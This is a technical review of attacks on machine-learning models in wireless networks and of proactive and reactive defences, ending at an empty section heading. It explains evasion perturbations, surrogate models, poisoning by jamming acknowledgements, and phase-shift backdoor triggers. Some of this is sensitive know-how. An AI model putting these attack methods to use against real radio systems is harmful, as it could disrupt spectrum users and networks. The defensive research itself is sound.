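# Reactive and Proactive Defence Against Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Systems

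## How wireless machine learning is attacked, and what counts as reactive or proactive

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an attacker can make a trained model give wrong answers or corrupt the data from which a model learns, and how the model's owner can respond. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date its beginnings to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a filter. The subject drew wide attention only from 2014, after researchers showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a deep neural network misidentify the object in it. Attacks on radio systems followed a few years later. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, made a neural network that recognises radio signals fail by adding signals no stronger than the background noise.

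A defender can strengthen a model before anyone attacks it (proactive defence), or detect attacks and respond to them (reactive defence). Researchers use both terms loosely, so one author can call a defence proactive while another calls the same defence reactive.

### What learned models do in a radio network

Modulation classification is the field's usual test task. A transmitter encodes bits by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. QPSK uses four phases, while 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. A receiver that does not know the scheme, such as a spectrum monitor, has to identify it from the signal.

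Spectrum sensing means deciding whether a channel is free. In the CBRS band in the United States (3550 to 3700 MHz), 5G systems must leave a channel when a sensing network detects radar on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) models a neural network that decides whether radar is present. Beam-selection models choose the direction in which an antenna array concentrates its energy. Power-control models set how much power each user gets. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks on power-control models for large antenna arrays often lead to allocations that the wireless network cannot carry out.

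Traffic steering, which moves users between cells to spread the load, is part of managing the whole network. O-RAN, a mobile network architecture with open interfaces, gives such decisions to two controllers. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) describes a slower controller that sets policy and manages the learned models through applications called rApps, and a faster one that controls the radio equipment in near real time. The faster controller's applications, called xApps, act on a timescale of about 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and third parties can write them. According to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025), xApps and rApps already use performance measurements they extract from the network for tasks such as energy saving, interference detection and resource scheduling.

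A modulation classifier works on raw samples of the received signal, called I/Q samples. Any wave near a given carrier frequency is the sum of a cosine and a sine at that frequency. The strength of the cosine is the in-phase value, I, and the strength of the sine is the quadrature value, Q. A digital receiver records a stream of these pairs. Each pair is a point on a plane, or one complex number, whose distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is the wave's phase. QPSK samples cluster around four angles, and noise spreads the clusters out.

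Most experiments on modulation classifiers use I/Q samples from the RadioML datasets, above all the simulated dataset RML2016.10a. According to Sadeghi and Larsson, it contains 220,000 examples of 11 modulations at 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 dB to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Each example holds 128 I values and 128 Q values. Researchers usually train on half the examples and test on the other half, and the model they usually attack is VT-CNN2, a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Because the dataset and the network's code are public, many results are comparable, but also narrow. In *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning*, Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues (2020) warned that researchers were tailoring their work to the available data, producing a glut of papers on modulation recognition and few on other signal-classification tasks. They added that simulated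 data rarely capture all the effects of real channels and radios.

### An attack that has to travel through the air

An evasion attack is a small crafted change to the input of a trained model that makes it give a wrong output. Someone who attacks an image classifier can edit the file. A radio attacker can only transmit, and the receiver picks up the sum of everything on the channel. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the received signal as

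$$r = H_t\,x + H_a\,\delta + n .$$

Here $x$ is the legitimate signal, $\delta$ the attacker's perturbation and $n$ the receiver's noise. $H_t$ and $H_a$ are the channel gains to the receiver from the transmitter and the attacker, respectively. Each gain has one complex value per sample, so a channel weakens a signal and rotates its phase. A power budget, $\|\delta\|_2^2 \le P_{max}$, keeps the attack's transmit power low and the attack hard to notice.

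The attacker's problem is to find a small $\delta$ that changes the classifier's answer. An exact solution is impractical for a neural network, and the usual approximation is the fast gradient method. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, the number that training makes small, for a model with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ and a correct label $y$. Near $x$ the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x + r_x, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + r_x^{T}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

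Among all perturbations $r_x$ of a fixed length $\varepsilon$, the one that points along the gradient raises this expression most. So the attacker uses

$$r_x = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2}.$$

To force a particular mistake, such as making the classifier read QPSK as 16-QAM, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label and steps against the gradient instead. The better-known fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each element of the gradient. Radio researchers tend to prefer the version above because the squared length of $r_x$ corresponds to its power. Sadeghi and Larsson's refinement of that version tries each wrong label in turn, uses bisection to find the smallest $\varepsilon$ that produces the error, and keeps the perturbation with the smallest $\varepsilon$ overall. Projected gradient descent, also common in this literature,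 takes many small gradient steps and after each one brings the perturbation back within the allowed size.

The standard measure of an attack's size is the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which is the power of the attacker's added signal divided by the power of the legitimate signal. Suppose the legitimate signal arrives with a power of 100 units, the noise with 10 and the perturbation with 1. The perturbation-to-signal ratio is then 1/100, or −20 dB. Adding the signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB gives a perturbation-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, so the perturbation is ten times weaker than the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson treat a perturbation at or below the noise level as practically imperceptible. These powers are measured at the receiver, so if the attacker's path weakens signals a thousand times more than the legitimate path does, the attacker must transmit at ten times the legitimate transmitter's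 power to achieve the same −20 dB.

The perturbation's phase at the receiver matters as much as its power. If the attacker's channel shifts the perturbation by half a cycle, its sign flips, and it lowers the loss it was designed to raise. Kim and colleagues found that perturbations designed without regard to the channel fail to fool the classifier within a limited power budget. They instead choose $\delta$ so that $H_a\delta$, the perturbation as it arrives, lines up with the gradient. But a perturbation fitted to one receiver's channel does not fool a second receiver elsewhere unless the attacker designs it for both channels.

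Noise at the receiver also limits attacks. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports simulations in which noise added after the perturbation could make "universal" attacks, which use one fixed waveform for every signal, completely ineffective. Projected gradient descent, which tailors the perturbation to the signal, still worked under heavy noise, but tailoring requires the attacker to know the signal at the moment it arrives.

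Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi list further ways in which radio differs from an image file. The attacker and the victim receive different inputs because they are in different places, with different channels and interference. They may also collect different kinds of data, such as raw I/Q samples for one and only signal strengths for the other. The attacker cannot read the victim's output either. A base station does not announce that it has judged a channel idle, so an outsider has to infer this from what it does next. These differences make the attack harder, although broadcasting helps the attacker because one transmission can reach many victims. On balance, as Kim and colleagues point out, an experiment that adds a perturbation directly to a dataset's stored samples shows the attacker's best case, and much of the literature uses this method.

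The inputs to models in O-RAN controllers are measurements in a database or on an interface. For an attacker who gains access to these measurements, changing them is much more like editing a file than transmitting over a channel.

### Four kinds of attack

Many attacks begin with a surrogate model, which the attacker trains on observable data to imitate the behaviour of the victim's model. It need not reproduce the model itself. This step is also called an exploratory or inference attack. In the 5G scenario that Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi simulate, a base station senses the channel and transmits if it detects no radar, and the receiving phone returns a short acknowledgement. The attacker cannot directly observe whether the base station classified the channel as "idle" or "busy", but can overhear the acknowledgements. The attacker therefore records signal strengths, labels each record by whether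 an acknowledgement followed, and trains a network on 500 such records. On another 500, the surrogate correctly predicted every acknowledgement and was wrong in 4.8% of the cases without one.

Once the attacker has a surrogate model, it can attempt evasion. In this scenario, the attacker transmits during the brief sensing period before a predicted transmission, so that the base station mistakes an idle channel for a busy one and stays silent. This takes less time and energy than jamming the data itself. The term "evasion" is slightly loose here because the interference need not be a finely crafted waveform, but the attack still targets the learned model's input.

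Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or retrain a model. Suppose the base station collects its model's mistakes for retraining, and records an "idle" prediction as wrong whenever it transmits and receives no acknowledgement. An attacker who jams transmissions that would have succeeded causes the station to record correct predictions as mistakes, and each round of retraining makes the model worse.

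A Trojan attack, or backdoor, interferes with a model during both training and use. The attacker adds a few altered examples to the training data, each with a trigger and a false label. In the wireless version, the trigger is a small phase shift that does not change the signal's amplitude. The trained model classifies ordinary signals correctly, so routine tests do not reveal the tampering, but it misclassifies any signal the attacker later sends with the same phase shift.

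*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* adopts a longer list for O-RAN, consisting of ten attacks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. Input manipulation on that list corresponds to evasion, data poisoning to poisoning, and model stealing to building surrogates.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely. For attacks over the air, Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, the exact input at the receiver, and the channel $H_a$. They also assume that the perturbation arrives synchronised with the signal. Few real attackers could meet all these conditions, but the case is studied because it gives an upper bound on the damage.

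*Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives a wireless example of partial, or grey-box, knowledge, in which the attacker has an estimate of the channel or knows its statistics but does not know its exact value.

A black-box attacker has no access to the model and usually designs its attack on a surrogate, since a perturbation that fools one network tends to fool another. Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation on a substitute network quite different in design from VT-CNN2, then shifted it randomly in time so that it needed no synchronisation. It did nearly as much damage as the white-box version, but the experiment did not include a channel between attacker and receiver. Adesina and colleagues note that a surrogate trained on overheard signals inherits the distortions of the channel through which the attacker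 received them, so it may be a poorer copy than a laboratory substitute. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker at least knows what task the model performs and roughly what sort of data it uses. Whether the attacker also knows the defence is a separate question, and for many defences it determines whether they work.

### Two strategies and an ambiguous word

A proactive defence is a measure the defender takes before observing any attack, to make the model or system harder to mislead. A reactive defence responds to a detected attack by rejecting the input, falling back on a conventional algorithm, or retraining the model.

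So far this seems clear enough. The trouble is that "reactive" has two established meanings.

Much of the deep-learning literature uses "reactive" for any defence that acts on individual inputs at run time. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) counts a defence as reactive if it detects attacked inputs after the network has been built, and as proactive if it makes the network more robust before attackers generate adversarial examples. *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives feature squeezing as an example of a reactive defence. The system classifies both an image and a coarsened copy of it, and flags the image if the two results differ by more than a threshold, but the system itself remains unchanged.

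In the older security literature, reacting means learning from past attacks. Biggio and Roli give the example of spam. Around 2005, spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with text-recognition software. Spammers then obscured the images with random noise, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features. Being proactive, in this literature, means that the designer simulates attacks and prepares countermeasures before deployment. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) compare proactive measures to thickening the walls of a vault, because they make an attacker take longer to degrade the system. They compare reactive measures to fitting an alarm, because they help the defender notice and repair the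 damage sooner.

A run-time detector can stop the first attack if it recognises it, but it does not improve with experience. A defender who learns from past attacks must suffer at least one, but may then be ready for kinds of attack that nobody had foreseen. Evidence that one of these defences works is therefore only weak evidence that the other does.

Detectors are also hard to classify as reactive or proactive. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) proposes "neural rejection", in which a modulation classifier refuses to label suspicious inputs. The mechanism is proactive in that it is prepared before deployment, using noisy training examples and softened labels, but reactive in that only a suspicious input triggers it. Biggio and Roli's scheme of defences lists attack detection under both headings. A detector installed in advance stays fixed,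 so attackers can study it, and it is designed around the attacks its makers imagined. In those respects it is more like a hardened model than a defender who adapts.

What triggers a defence is a better test of whether it is reactive or proactive than the phase in which it runs. *SoK* (2023), a review of defences for network intrusion detection, classifies by phase, placing proactive defences in training and reactive ones at inference, as an extra layer around a model that remains vulnerable. By that test, randomised smoothing would be reactive, because it classifies many noisy copies of an input at inference and takes the majority vote. But it does this for every input, whether or not anyone is attacking. Methods that clean the input are also hard to classify by phase. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) lists denoising as proactive and input reconstruction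 as reactive, though both try to remove the attacker's changes. Classifying by trigger also fits the defence that Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi call proactive, in which a base station deliberately makes a few wrong decisions to spoil the attacker's surrogate model. The base station makes these errors during operation, but does not wait for an attack.

| Defence | When the defender builds it | When it acts | Classification |
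|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (training on attacked inputs with correct labels) | Before deployment | On every input | Proactive |
| Randomised smoothing | Before deployment | On every input | Proactive |
| Deliberate wrong decisions | Before deployment | On selected decisions, attack or no attack | Proactive |
| Denoising or input reconstruction | Before deployment | On every input, or only on flagged ones | Depends on the trigger |
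| Detector or neural rejection | Before deployment | When an input looks suspicious | Borderline: built proactively, acts reactively |
| Fallback to a conventional algorithm | Before deployment | After an alarm | Reactive |
| Retraining on observed attacks | After an attack | On later inputs | Reactive, in the sense of learning from the past |

Retraining is the only defence listed here that is built after an attack. It is also the only one that gives the attacker a new opening, because the attacker can send data that makes the system learn the wrong thing, as happened to the base station with the false mistakes.

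## The case for hardening models in advance

Biggio and Roli argue for proactive defence because a designer who only reacts to attacks, as in the arms race over spam, cannot prevent one that nobody has seen before. They want the designer to think like an attacker as well before deployment by listing the relevant threats, simulating the attacks, adding countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeating the process. The argument has some force for a base station that shares a channel with radar, because the first successful attack may already cause the interference that the sensing model is meant to prevent.

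To simulate an attack, the designer has to specify the attacker's goal, what it knows and which inputs it can change. Those three choices define an optimisation problem whose solution is the best attack available to that attacker. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) give an example in which the victim is a jammer. The jammer listens for BPSK, a two-phase modulation that many protocols use for preambles and acknowledgements, because destroying those short pieces makes the rest of a transmission useless. The attacker is the transmitter, which aims to make the jammer's classifier mistake its BPSK for QPSK. It can alter its own waveform, but its intended receiver must still decode the bits about as reliably as before. The cautious choice about the attacker's knowledge is to simulate a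 white-box attacker.

### Training on attacked signals

The most direct use of simulated attacks is to train on them. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small after an attacker has done its worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

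The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the fast gradient method, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem. In practice, the defender draws a batch of signals, computes a perturbation for each one, keeps the correct labels, and updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch. Each update changes the gradients, so the defender must compute new perturbations for the next batch.

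Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the defender uses the perturbation found by a practical attack instead. That perturbation may be well short of the worst case, and a model trained on a weak attack may resist only weak attacks. Many defenders therefore use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, even though it multiplies the computation needed for training.

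Radio researchers usually mix attacked and clean signals. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, minimise

$$\gamma\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta,x_{adv},y)$$

with $\gamma = 1/2$, the value that gave them the best accuracy on both kinds of signal. They tested VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a. Against a small attack ($\varepsilon = 0.005$), adversarial training effectively raised the accuracy of the classifier. Against larger ones it lost its effect.

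Recent designs add to this recipe. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the small convolutional network with a transformer, a network that relates every part of its input to every other part. Each training step generates attacked copies of the signals by projected gradient descent and minimises two losses, which together harden the classifier and train a detector. The first measures errors in assigning clean and attacked signals to the 11 modulations, and the second measures errors in telling attacked signals from clean ones using the indicator token, an extra element of the network.

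*Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026), a survey, still ranks adversarial training among the most effective empirical defences, despite the computation it takes. "Empirical" here means that the evidence consists of researchers' failed attacks, which cannot rule out a better attack. The survey also describes algorithms for beamforming (shaping an antenna array's beam) that are designed around a bound on the worst perturbation. They apply the min-max idea to a task other than classification.

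### Changing how the network learns

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder compresses the input into a narrow middle layer, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that layer. Because the middle layer cannot carry everything, the network has to keep the features that matter most for rebuilding the signal. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues reasoned that it would therefore discard a small perturbation.

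They used four of the 24 modulations in a dataset from the company DeepSig: BPSK, QPSK, 8-PSK and 16-QAM. Each example had 1,024 I/Q pairs, which they interleaved into a row of 2,048 real numbers. Their encoder narrowed from 2,048 neurons to 256 through convolutional layers, and the decoder mirrored it. They trained the pair to minimise the mean squared difference between input and output, which needs no modulation labels. Then they discarded the decoder and moved the encoder's weights into a classifier of the same shape, so the deployed classifier is no larger than an ordinary one.

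Without an attack, the conventionally trained classifier came close to 100% accuracy on signals with a signal-to-noise ratio above 14 dB. The fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cut its accuracy by 30% or more on average. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues report that pre-training made that loss significantly smaller, and they show the gain in accuracy curves and confusion matrices. Some loss remained, and they proposed combining pre-training with other methods.

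Pre-training helped in two tests, one in which the attacker knew the deployed classifier's weights and one in which the attacker knew everything except the weights and built the perturbations on a conventionally trained network of the same design. In the second test, though, the conventional network did slightly better on unattacked signals. The evidence is still thin, because four modulations at high signal-to-noise ratio make an easy task and the researchers did not send the attacked signals over the air. Hardening a model this way may also weaken a detector that watches the model's outputs. When the researchers compared the classifier's outputs on 50 attacked and 50 clean signals, a statistical test separated the two sets easily for the conventional network but much less reliably for the pre-trained one.

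Other researchers try to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the signal. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) applies this approach to modulation classification and draws on 2025 work on generative models that learn to remove noise.

Defensive distillation changes the labels instead. A classifier's last layer produces a score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with

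$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose a noisy 16-QAM signal has logits of 4 for 16-QAM, 2 for 64-QAM and 0 for QPSK. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T = 4$ they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which preserves more of what the network has learned about how similar the modulations are.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature $T$ and records its probabilities for every training signal. A second network, usually of the same design, learns to reproduce these soft labels at the same temperature. The defender then deploys the second network with $T$ set to 1. During training, its logits grew large enough to match the soft labels after division by, say, 20. Without that division, the largest logit dominates, and nearly every output is almost exactly 0 or 1. A small change to the input then barely changes the probabilities,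 so the gradient of the loss is close to zero and gives the attacker little guidance.

Defensive distillation may harden a model by using soft labels to teach it a smoother boundary between classes. The tiny gradients it produces are weaker protection because they mostly hide the boundary. The fast gradient method divides the gradient by its own length, so a small gradient stops it only when rounding errors obscure its direction, and an attacker who knows about the temperature can compute the gradient from the logits instead. *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (2022) pursues the first benefit, with better labels for modulation classifiers. Researchers have also tried distillation on an O-RAN testbed.

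### Limiting the influence of any group of sensors

In cooperative spectrum sensing, many sensors each measure the energy on a channel and report it to a fusion centre, which decides whether the channel is free and broadcasts its decision. An attacker who controls some of the sensors can send false reports.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *When Attackers Meet AI*, built such an attack around a surrogate model that learns to predict the centre's broadcast decisions from the attacker's own sensor readings. Once the predictions are accurate enough, the attacker alters its reports by the smallest amount that should flip the decision. The researchers tested the attack against eight existing defences, using real measurements of television channels from 20 sensors. The attacker disrupted 8% of time slots on average with two malicious sensors and 72% with ten.

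Most of those defences look for sensors whose reports seem abnormal, but honest sensors can look abnormal too. In one public dataset, the signal strength of a single television channel ranged from −45 to −100 dBm across 5,282 places in Atlanta, and readings also change from hour to hour. Malicious sensors can also report accurately between attacks to earn the centre's trust. Luo and colleagues concluded that the centre should limit how much any group of sensors can influence it, instead of trying to identify the malicious ones.

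They define a group's influence as the share of its possible reports that would flip the decision. All the sensors together have an influence of 1. For a group of $s$ sensors out of $n$, up to half of them, the cap on influence is

$$\kappa(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c_1(s-n/2)}}-c_2\sum_{j} d_j .$$

The fraction rises from near zero for a very small group to one half for a group of $n/2$. With $n = 20$ and $c_1 = 0.5$, it is about 1% for one sensor, 5% for four and 27% for eight. The sum lowers the cap for groups whose behaviour has changed. Each $d_j$ is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of sensor $j$'s current readings and that of its training data. If eight sensors have drifted by 0.3 each and $c_2 = 0.05$, their cap falls from 27% to 15%. (Luo and colleagues also give the constants the other way round, but with $c_1 = 0.05$ a single sensor would start from a cap of 39%, which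 defeats the purpose.)

When a group's measured influence exceeds its cap, the centre reduces the group's weight to the cap. Twenty sensors form over a million possible groups, so the researchers checked only the 6,195 groups of four or fewer. Checking larger groups brought almost no further benefit. The caps had the following effect with a fusion centre that already weighted sensors by trust.

| Malicious sensors out of 20 | Time slots disrupted without caps | Time slots disrupted with caps |
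|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 21% | 5% |
| 6 | 34% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 45% | 9.5% |

The caps removed more than three quarters of the disruption at every size of attack, but caused a few more errors when there was no attack. They were less effective alone. In a test with a different decision rule and eight malicious sensors, they reduced disruption from 85% to 27%. Four rival defences reduced it only to between 31% and 38%, but a channel disrupted about a quarter of the time is still hardly secure. The caps are also designed on the assumption that the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

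Influence limits fall between proactive and reactive defences when classified by what triggers them. The designer sets the rule in advance and it needs no alarm, but it changes a group's weight only when the measured influence exceeds the cap. Luo and colleagues accept that the rule will sometimes penalise an honest sensor whose surroundings have changed, but argue that such a sensor should have less weight anyway because its training data no longer describe it.

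### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

All the defences so far rest on experiments. Randomised smoothing offers a proof. If $f$ is an existing classifier and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, the majority vote over noisy copies of the input is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbed input $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

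$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable has a 90% chance of falling below $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, which is about 1.28.

The formula follows from how much two clouds of noise overlap. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud of width $\sigma$, and a perturbation shifts its centre by $\|\delta\|_2$. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so $f$ gives mostly the same answers on both. Class $A$ loses the largest share of answers when the boundary of its region is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Even then, its share cannot fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Likewise, the runner-up's share cannot rise above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. These two bounds are equal when $\|\delta\|_2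 = R$, so $A$ must remain the most common answer for any shorter perturbation.

The guarantee holds regardless of how $f$ works or how the attacker chose $\delta$, so it applies even if the attacker knows every parameter of the network. In practice the defender estimates the vote shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to modulation classifiers in the same work that introduced their channel-aware attacks. They chose it because the receiver would not know which attack to expect. They first used the noise only in training, adding $k$ noisy copies of each training signal. With $k = 10$, a noise level of $\sigma = 0.001$ or 0.005 improved accuracy over the original classifier at every attack strength they tried. This is unusual for a defence, and they attributed it to the training set, which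 had fewer examples than the network had parameters, so extra copies helped regardless of any attack. Of the two noise levels, $\sigma = 0.001$ protected better against weak perturbations and $\sigma = 0.005$ against strong ones. Stronger noise degraded performance. Adding more copies made the classifier more robust but slowed training.

They then added the noise at test time as well, classifying 20 noisy copies of each signal with $\sigma = 0.001$. In one case, an attacker had perturbed a 64-QAM signal to look like 16-QAM. The classifier labelled 14 copies as 64-QAM and six as 16-QAM. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.115, above the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence, so the classifier returned no label. In another case, the attacker had disguised 64-QAM as 8-PSK, and the classifier labelled all 20 copies as 64-QAM.

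Two signals illustrate the method but are too few to show how often it works. The vote test also establishes only that the leading class really leads. To calculate how large a perturbation that lead can withstand, the defender needs a lower bound on $p_A$ to use in the formula. Twenty unanimous votes support a bound of only about 0.86 at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about $1.1\sigma$.

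Zhang and colleagues certified with 10,000 copies per signal and 99.9% confidence, and added a low-pass filter. The filter should remove more of the attack than of the signal because clean signals in RML2016.10a have most of their energy at low frequencies, while perturbations from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent have theirs spread widely. For most modulations the difference was about 1 dB. For AM-SSB, an analogue modulation that occupies only one side of the carrier, the filter instead removed more of the signal (almost 10 dB) than of the perturbation (3 dB).

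If the filter comes after the added noise, it becomes part of $f$, and the formula for $R$ stands. If it comes before the noise, the defender divides $R$ by the filter's Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which the filter can stretch the distance between two inputs. Combining the filter with noise raised accuracy under attack by an average of 19.37% for the fast gradient sign method and 18.21% for projected gradient descent. It also worked at attack strengths where adversarial training no longer did.

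The certified results are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtered smoothing beats both adversarial training and plain smoothing, but their description of the comparison has plain smoothing consistently outperforming the other models. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for choosing smoothing over adversarial training than for adding the filter.

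### What the guarantee is worth over the air

A certified radius is a length in the space of I/Q samples, and it becomes meaningful only when set against the signal. Take 128 I/Q pairs with a mean power of 1. Their total energy is 128. Let the smoothing noise have $\sigma = 0.1$ on each I value and each Q value, and let $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Then

$$R=\frac{0.1}{2}\,(1.2816+1.2816)\approx 0.128 .$$

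The largest perturbation inside the radius has an energy of $R^2 \approx 0.0164$. Dividing this by 128 gives a perturbation-to-signal ratio of about 0.00013, or −39 dB.

The certified power is very low. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the receiver's noise is at −10 dB relative to the signal, so a perturbation as strong as the noise would have nearly 800 times the certified power. Wang and colleagues cite attacks on Wi-Fi fingerprinting, which locates a device from the pattern of its channel, that succeeded over 90% of the time at about −18 dB. The task is different, but that is 21 dB above the certified level, or more than 100 times the power.

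A larger majority increases $R$ only up to a limit. If all 10,000 copies agree, the bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9993 and $R$ is about $3.2\sigma$, or −31 dB in the example. Adding more noise also increases $R$, but it makes the signal harder to classify. To certify −20 dB with the same 90% of the votes, the defender would need $\sigma \approx 0.88$, and the added noise would have about 1.6 times the power of the signal. A signal received at 10 dB above the noise would then reach the classifier at about 2 dB below it, where a 90% majority is much harder to get. With $\sigma = 0.1$, smoothing lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 1 dB.

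The certificate is only a lower bound on robustness. A smoothed classifier may well withstand perturbations far outside the certified radius, but the defender has to rely on experiments to show that it does.

Radio suits the guarantee in one respect. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that smoothing covers additive perturbations. An attacker can rotate or crop an image to fool a classifier, and neither change is a small additive perturbation. A third party attacking a receiver over the air can only add a waveform to what arrives. The certificate covers every direction the perturbation might take, so it holds however well the attacker knows the channel and synchronises with the signal.

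The certificate also applies to the perturbation as received, after the channel has weakened it. If the attacker's path loses 20 dB more than the legitimate one, the attacker can transmit 19 dB below the legitimate transmitter's power and remain inside the radius in the example. The same certificate therefore covers more powerful attackers if the defender can keep them at a distance, for example with a fence around the site. Otherwise the attacker can move closer or increase power, and the receiver cannot check whether a perturbation far below its own noise is within the limit.

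Ordinary changes in the legitimate signal also count against the radius. Rotating the signal by a small angle moves it a distance of roughly its length times the angle in radians. In the example, a rotation of about two thirds of a degree reaches $R$, and phase errors of several degrees between a transmitter and a receiver are common. A certificate for one received signal therefore does not guarantee anything about the same transmission received a moment later through a slightly different channel.

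Published radii are hard to compare because, as *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows, a certificate applies only in the space where the defender adds the noise. A radius for a waveform therefore makes a different claim from a radius for features computed from it. The paper recommends reporting the radius relative to the signal, along with how the input was scaled and any processing after adding noise. Papers on modulation classifiers need to report these details too. Zhang and colleagues give their noise level as $\sigma = 0.001$ and also call that number the variance. Their largest possible radius is about 0.003 if the number is the standard deviation, as the formula requires, or about 0.1 if it is the variance. Judging how strong an attack the classifier withstands also requires knowing the energy of the signals.

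### Attacks that nobody anticipated

The standard objection to hardening is that it protects only against attacks the designer anticipated. Kim and colleagues make this objection to adversarial training because the receiver would have to know which kind of attack to train on. Zhang and colleagues add that adversarially trained classifiers have failed against attacks not included in their training.

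One response is to train on several attack methods, as *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) does. It generates the attacked signals with a set of substitute models, so the classifier trains on perturbations built on other networks, like those a black-box attacker would use. The method is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many related tasks to perform better on a new one. The loss combines attacked and clean signals, as in ordinary adversarial training.

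This is a good reply when only the attack algorithm is new. Most evasion attacks on modulation classifiers search for a small additive perturbation that raises the loss, and a model that resists the strongest searches will probably resist a new one limited to perturbations of the same size. The reply is weaker when the attack is of a new kind. For example, spammers evaded filters that checked only message text by moving their words into images, and training those filters on altered words would not have helped.

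Certification fully answers the part of the objection that concerns algorithms, because the proof covers every perturbation within the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. The designer still has to anticipate the form and size of the attack, and on present numbers size is the main obstacle. Adversarial training can target perturbations strong enough to matter but gives no guarantee against them, and the perturbations that smoothing provably covers may be too weak to matter. Neither method protects the training data, so if an attacker has planted a Trojan in $f$, smoothing may certify the wrong answer.

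Influence limits are an alternative defence that makes no assumption about how malicious sensors choose their reports. They require only a majority of honest sensors and a reasonable cap on each sensor's influence. An unfamiliar attack is therefore less likely to defeat them than to defeat a trained classifier. However, they work only where a decision draws on many independent inputs, which rules out a receiver with one antenna and one stream of samples.

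## The case for detecting attacks as they happen

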